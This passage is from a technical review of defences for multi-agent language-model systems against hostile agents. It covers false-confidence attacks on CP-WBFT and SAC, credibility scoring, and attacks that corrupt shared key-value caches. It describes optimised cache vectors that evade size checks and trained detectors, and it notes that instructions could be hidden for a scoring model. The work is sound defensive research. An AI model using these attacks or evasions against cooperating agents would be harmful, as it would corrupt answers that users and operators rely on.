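2. It scores each answer it receives. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem itself before judging the answer.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
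4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 calls to a language model.

Texts cannot be averaged, so step 4 uses a prompt instead, and W-MSR's proof of convergence does not apply. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Anand and Pappas in which LLM agents failed to converge in cases where the theory for numerical systems guarantees convergence.

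Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is weak because the receiving agent assigns the scores. If it mistakenly gives one correct answer 0.1, it can keep a hostile answer scoring 0.2. The proof also holds only when the receiving agent is reliable. An agent that gives its own answer 0.2 will keep a hostile answer scoring 0.3, even if the answers from all its reliable neighbours score 0.9.

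Most tests used four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, with F = 3 to cover the weaker agents and the adversary. The adversary sent an answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often, in per cent, most of the non-adversarial agents in a fully connected network ended with the right answer.

| Task | Stronger model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
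| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 49.0 | 78.0 |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT-25, with three adversaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0 | 93.3 |

The results show that false confidence defeats CP-WBFT, but they are weaker evidence about SAC, which ignores the adversary's claimed confidence and only had to reject an irrelevant answer. An attacker targeting SAC would send a persuasive wrong answer, or one with hidden instructions for the model that scores it. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary and list this as a limitation.

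The tests also lack the simplest baseline, a majority vote before any discussion. On HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every question correctly at the start. They were four of the seven agents, so a majority vote would have been correct every time. After six rounds of SAC, their accuracy was 93.3%.

Discussion helped more on MATH-500, where accuracy in the fully connected network rose from 68% to 72% for the stronger agents and from 42% to 55% for the weaker ones. In the 100-problem test, the weaker agents improved from 26% to 34%, but the stronger ones fell from 81% to 78%.

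### How the criticisms of the earlier systems hold up

DecentLLMs uses the geometric median, not the "geometric-mean filter" that Lee and colleagues describe. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. In the published example, the hostile evaluator gave 0 to all nine honest workers. With a geometric mean, that evaluator alone would have reduced every honest answer's score to 0.

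Their other criticisms of DecentLLMs are fairer. They say it is brittle when scores vary widely, which Jo and Park concede could happen, and that every worker must be able to reach every evaluator, which the protocol requires. However, they did not run DecentLLMs in their experiments. The abstract on the ICML 2026 conference site describes existing methods as relying on leaders or self-reported confidence, but DecentLLMs uses neither.

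Lee and colleagues also say that CP-WBFT relies on self-reported confidence. This is true of the prompt-level probe, which their adversary exploited, but it leaves out the hidden-level probe, which gave the best results in the original paper. The criticism still applies to the hidden-level probe in a peer-to-peer network, where agents would have to report their own readings.

Lee and colleagues are right that CP-WBFT's results vary widely between networks. With the hidden-level probe, the agents' final accuracy ranged from 29%, in a star-shaped network with a weak agent at the centre, to 100%. But the answer chosen for the group was correct on all ten mathematics problems in every network. Lee and colleagues mention only these problems, although the original tests also included safety questions.

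### Credibility scores learned over time

DecentLLMs, CP-WBFT and SAC treat each question separately, so an agent that misleads the group on one question starts the next with a clean record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, instead give each agent a credibility score between 0 and 1 that changes with its record. After each question, an LLM judge rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c to it. The update is

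new score = old score × (1 + η·c·r)

where η sets the speed of learning. If η = 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.5 and is fully responsible for a completely wrong answer drops to 0.45. After 20 such answers, its score is about 0.06. The system gives more weight to answers from agents with higher scores.

The main tests had three hostile agents among five, and some had four. Defending against a hostile majority is possible because the judge provides information from outside the group, much as the server's own data does in FLTrust.

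Adding credibility scores to the coordinator raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 agents from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Majority voting was even more accurate, although most agents were hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion, which weakened the attack. They attribute the lower accuracy with credibility scores to the judge's errors in estimating contributions.

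The method depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with a much smaller model as the judge, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. On 50 programming questions, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, a single agent scored 32% before discussion, while the team with credibility scores reached at most 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be better to give the task directly to a stronger judge if one is available.

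The experiments include two rules similar to Krum. One, used as a baseline, selects the answer with the greatest total similarity to the others, like the medoid in the 2017 Krum experiments. It did worse than credibility scoring, but no rule of this kind could be expected to work when most agents are hostile. The other, used in a different part of the study, selects the answer whose embedding is nearest to the average embedding. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers could defeat this rule if one shifted the average and the other submitted a vector near the shifted average. Weighting the average by credibility raised the share of fully correct answers on GSM8K from 54.0% to 57.6%.

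An attacker could still answer honestly until its credibility score was high and then lie when it mattered most. The scores also lose their value if an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity.

### What f means when agents fail together

The limits on f are all expressed as numbers of agents, which makes sense if agents mostly fail separately. Suppose nine agents each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, five or more of them are wrong on about 2% of questions. If they are copies of one model and always give the same answer, all nine are wrong on 20%. Real copies fall between these cases, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

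On the carnival question, six weak agents gave the same wrong answer. Krum would make this kind of shared failure worse, because it favours contributions with close neighbours. Adding more copies of the agents does not help, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

Counting the possible causes of failure is more useful. If nine agents run on three models, three per model, setting f = 3 allows for the failure of any one model and still satisfies Krum's condition n ≥ 2f + 3. This assumes the models have different weaknesses, which may not be true if their training data is similar.

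By this measure, DecentLLMs is better protected than SAC. In the published example, its eight honest evaluators used eight different models from four companies, although three of the models came from OpenAI. In SAC's tests, the four stronger agents ran on the same model, so one shared mistake could affect four agents when F was 3. Each agent also used its own model to score the answers, so an agent that made a mistake might well give a high score to a neighbour's answer with the same mistake.

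Some attacks do not corrupt any agents. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests for groups of agents, includes individual and colluding Byzantine agents, but also false instructions in the user's question or in outside material that the agents read. If every agent receives the same false instruction, they can all follow the protocol and still produce the answer the attacker wants. No choice of f describes this danger, because none of the agents is Byzantine.

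## Language-model agents that share internal states

Most language-model agents exchange answers and explanations as text that a person can read, but in some newer systems one agent passes another its key-value cache, the vectors that a language model stores as it reads and writes. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero measured how much damage one hostile agent can do in such a system. They discuss Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean, but tested only simpler checks on the caches. A rule like Krum would work poorly in their setup because of how they divided the evidence among agents.

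### What a key-value cache holds

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. To produce the next token, the model compares a query vector with all the stored keys in each layer, weights each earlier token by how well its key matches, and takes the weighted average of the values. If two tokens have values of 2 and 10 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 4. Altering a token's key changes its weight, and altering its value changes what goes into the average.

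*Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that agents can share caches because the next token depends on the stored keys and values, not on the text itself. A second copy of the model can therefore place the sender's keys and values before its own and continue as if it had read the material. Brito and Baquero build on a protocol from *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), in which the sender also produces "latent thoughts". Instead of choosing a word, the sender feeds its last layer's output back in as its next input and adds the resulting keys and values to the cache.

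Caches are large. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, the main model in both studies, has 36 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. Every token therefore adds 73,728 numbers to the cache, or about 147 kilobytes at two bytes each.

People cannot check a cache by reading it, because each token's vectors depend on the earlier tokens as well as the token itself, and latent thoughts were never in words. Software can sometimes reconstruct text from a model's internal vectors, but knowing what the sender read would not reveal how altered numbers will affect the receiver.

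Studies disagree on whether sharing caches works better than sharing text. Zou and colleagues report that caches give accuracy up to 14.6% higher than text or a single agent, and answers about four times as fast. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested what produces such gains by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. On a set of mathematics problems, the right cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points and the wrong one raised it by 8.3, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the cache matching the question. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which caches and similar channels matched text but never outperformed it. Sharing caches may help more when the receiver lacks the sender's material. In that setting, *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports better results than text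 in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models.

### Dividing the evidence among specialists

Brito and Baquero took their main test from HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision problems that Li, Naito and Shirado presented in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one problem, a group must evacuate to a hill, a town or a city. Everyone knows that the town and the city have good shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. But only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. Two others each know half of the reason to avoid the tunnel to the town: a supply truck was heading there, and a fire has blocked it. An agent must combine these facts to work out that the hill is the right choice.

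In the 2026 study, every specialist agent receives the shared facts, and each hidden fact goes to exactly one specialist. Each problem has about four specialists. Each specialist sends a short written statement, called a commitment, and its full cache, which includes five latent thoughts. A coordinator then answers from the caches. In the comparison system, the coordinator receives only the written statements. The second task is HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected answer when there was no attack.

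| Task and model | Questions | Text | Caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-4B | 65 | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B | 65 | 26.2 | 41.5 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | 7,405 | 24.4 | 45.0 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B | 7,405 | 37.8 | 52.8 |

The difference in the first row, 22 correct answers against 15, could be due to chance. The HotPotQA results are much less likely to be. The caches averaged 279 megabytes per HiddenBench problem.

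HiddenBench is a poor test of evidence pooling for a model as small as Qwen3-4B. When Brito and Baquero gave the model all the facts in one prompt, it answered only 27.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 20.2% for specialists working alone. Most of its errors must therefore have some cause other than missing evidence. By contrast, Li and colleagues tested 15 leading models and found 80.7% accuracy for single agents with all the facts and 30.1% for groups that had to pool them.

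### One hostile specialist

In the main attacks, one specialist per problem was hostile. In the mildest attack, it argued for a chosen wrong answer. The other attacks left its written statement plausible and altered only the part of its cache that held the latent thoughts. One crude attack replaced the latent-thought vectors with random ones, and another multiplied them by eight. A more capable attacker, with access to the coordinator's weights, searched for vectors of normal size that made the correct answer less likely.

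The table shows the percentage of exact matches on HiddenBench with Qwen3-4B. Without an attack, it was 32.3% in the same series of runs.

| Attack | No defence | Text verifier | Size check | Hostile cache dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False argument | 23.1 | 20.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Random vectors | 0 | 15.4 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Vectors multiplied by eight | 0 | 13.8 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| Optimised vectors of normal size | 7.7 | not tested | 7.7 | 33.8 |

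A few corrupted vectors from one specialist ruined every answer, even though the other caches were intact. Reversing the sign of the vectors did no harm, and neither did random vectors of normal size. When the specialists shared text instead of caches, comparable attacks left accuracy between 28% and 32%, oddly higher than the 23.1% without an attack, but a test of only 65 problems can establish little.

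The text verifier reads each specialist's written statement and can exclude the specialist, but it has no access to the caches. Against false arguments, it excluded 33 of the 65 hostile specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones, which is hardly better than chance.

The size check is the closest the study comes to robust aggregation. It measures the size of each specialist's latent-thought keys and divides it by the median for the other specialists. If the largest ratio exceeds 1.25, the coordinator ignores that specialist. For example, with sizes of 9, 10, 11 and 80, the last specialist has a ratio of 8 and is ignored. The check caught both crude attacks on every problem and rejected no honest specialist. It did the same on all 7,405 HotPotQA questions, where it restored Qwen3-4B's accuracy from zero to about 43%. However, Brito and Baquero set the threshold after the fact, and the check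 removes at most one specialist. If two are hostile, the coordinator has to discard about half of the divided evidence to remove both.

The optimised attack passed the size check every time because its vectors stay within the normal range of sizes. They do their damage through their direction, much as A Little Is Enough does with gradients. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the attack cut accuracy from 47% to 16%. The attacker needs the model's weights and the correct answer, and has to repeat the search for each question. Vectors optimised for a neighbouring problem reduced HiddenBench accuracy only to 24.6%, and a single set meant for all problems did no harm.

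Brito and Baquero also trained a detector to recognise hostile caches. Once the attacker optimised against the detector as well, the detector caught none of the 65 hostile specialists, and accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 10.8% when specialists were dropped at random. Brito and Baquero conclude that looking for unusual caches is too brittle to rely on, and they make no general claim about robust fusion, meaning rules that combine caches safely despite hostile ones. They did not test Krum or its relatives, hostile majorities, a compromised coordinator or groups that mix different models, and they tested colluding specialists on only 16 problems.

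### Proving that a cache has not changed

Their preferred defence is a message authentication code, a short value computed from the data and a secret key. The code covers the cache, the written statement, and the identities of the specialist, session and model. If anyone without the key changes the cache on its way to the coordinator, the code no longer matches and the coordinator discards the cache. Unlike a signature in ACFA, the code does not prove to outsiders who sent a message, because anyone who can check a code can also create one.

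In the tests, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, as the mathematics predicts. Most of these tests compared stored records of the caches because the original runs had not kept the full data. Separate tests on actual vectors confirmed that the check rejects a vector if even one value is changed.

The last column of the attack table shows the results after the coordinator has dropped the altered cache. The code does not detect those attacks when the specialist itself is hostile, because the specialist has the key and can authenticate whatever it sends.

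Dropping a specialist also did surprisingly little harm. Accuracy was 33.8% with one specialist dropped and 32.3% with all present and honest. Yet in a separate analysis, 10 of 21 correct answers became wrong when the coordinator lost one particular specialist. Losing a specialist can evidently correct some answers as well as spoil others, which fits the earlier sign that the model uses the evidence poorly. The harm would probably be greater in a system that used its evidence well.

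KVMARK hides a faint pattern in the cache that only someone with the key can find. Beheshti and Xu report detecting the pattern 100% of the time under every attack, but the pattern can survive tampering. Their rule accepts a cache if its score is above 0.01, and honest caches average 0.307. One attack cut accuracy on school mathematics from 92.4% to 1.4% but lowered the score only to 0.302, so the receiver would have accepted the altered cache. A threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject some honest caches, which score as low as 0.291. With an authentication code, the receiver would have rejected the altered cache.

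The pattern is more useful for catching an agent that discards its input and invents a replacement. When the second agent in a chain did this, the first agent's pattern survived in only 3 of 500 cases. But Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent can read its input, mark its cache correctly and still pass on false content undetected.

### The agent with the decisive document

An authentic cache can still contain false information, so the coordinator also needs a way to judge content. Suppose three agents advise on whether a patient can safely take a drug. A has the notes from a recent check-up, B has the prescribing guidelines, and C has an old record of a severe allergic reaction to the drug. For simplicity, each agent reduces its view to a number between 0 (dangerous) and 1 (safe). A submits 0.8, B submits 0.9 and C submits 0.05.

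Krum needs at least five contributions to allow for one attacker, but a similar, simpler rule could average the two closest contributions. Here it would average A and B to get 0.85 and discard the contribution from C, the only agent that knows about the allergy. The median, 0.8, is no better. Changing the rule can't solve this, because the coordinator would receive the same three numbers if the record showed no allergy and C were lying.

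This goes beyond the problem of unlike data in federated learning, where the honest average is still a sensible target. Here the honest average is 0.58, which leans towards "safe", although one fact should settle the matter. With real caches, it is also unclear what to compare, because caches of different documents have different lengths and the tenth token of one has no relation to the tenth token of another. Even if the coordinator could measure distances, Krum might select a hostile contribution at the centre of widely scattered honest ones, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns.

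A proximity rule treats agreement as evidence of honesty, so it needs several agents that could have reported the same fact. Liu and colleagues describe a condition for distributed optimisation called 2f-redundancy, which requires the information held by any n − 2f of the n agents to lead to the same answer as the information held by any group of n − f that includes them. Without this redundancy, no algorithm can guarantee finding the honest agents' exact optimum despite f attackers. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that agents with different data can meet the condition if n − 2f honest agents have enough information to solve the whole problem.

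With three agents and one possible attacker, n − 2f is 1, so each agent would need enough information to answer alone. In general, every group of n − 2f agents must include an agent that holds the decisive fact, so at least 2f + 1 agents must hold it. For example, if only two agents hold the allergy record and their reports conflict, the coordinator cannot tell which report is false. With a third holder, the coordinator can rely on the majority, since at most one of the three reports is false.

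To allow for one attacker, three agents must read each document. With twelve agents and twelve documents of 1,000 tokens, each agent reads three documents instead of one, and the caches grow from about 1.8 to 5.3 gigabytes in total. Krum would need five agents that have read the same documents, because it compares whole contributions. The extra copies help less if all the agents run on one model, as they did in the 2026 study.

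Copying may be impossible if the documents are confidential, which is often why different agents hold them. If the hospital that issued the allergy record can sign it, C could send the coordinator the signed record itself. One honest holder could then establish that the record exists, however many agents disagree, but a hostile C could still withhold it.
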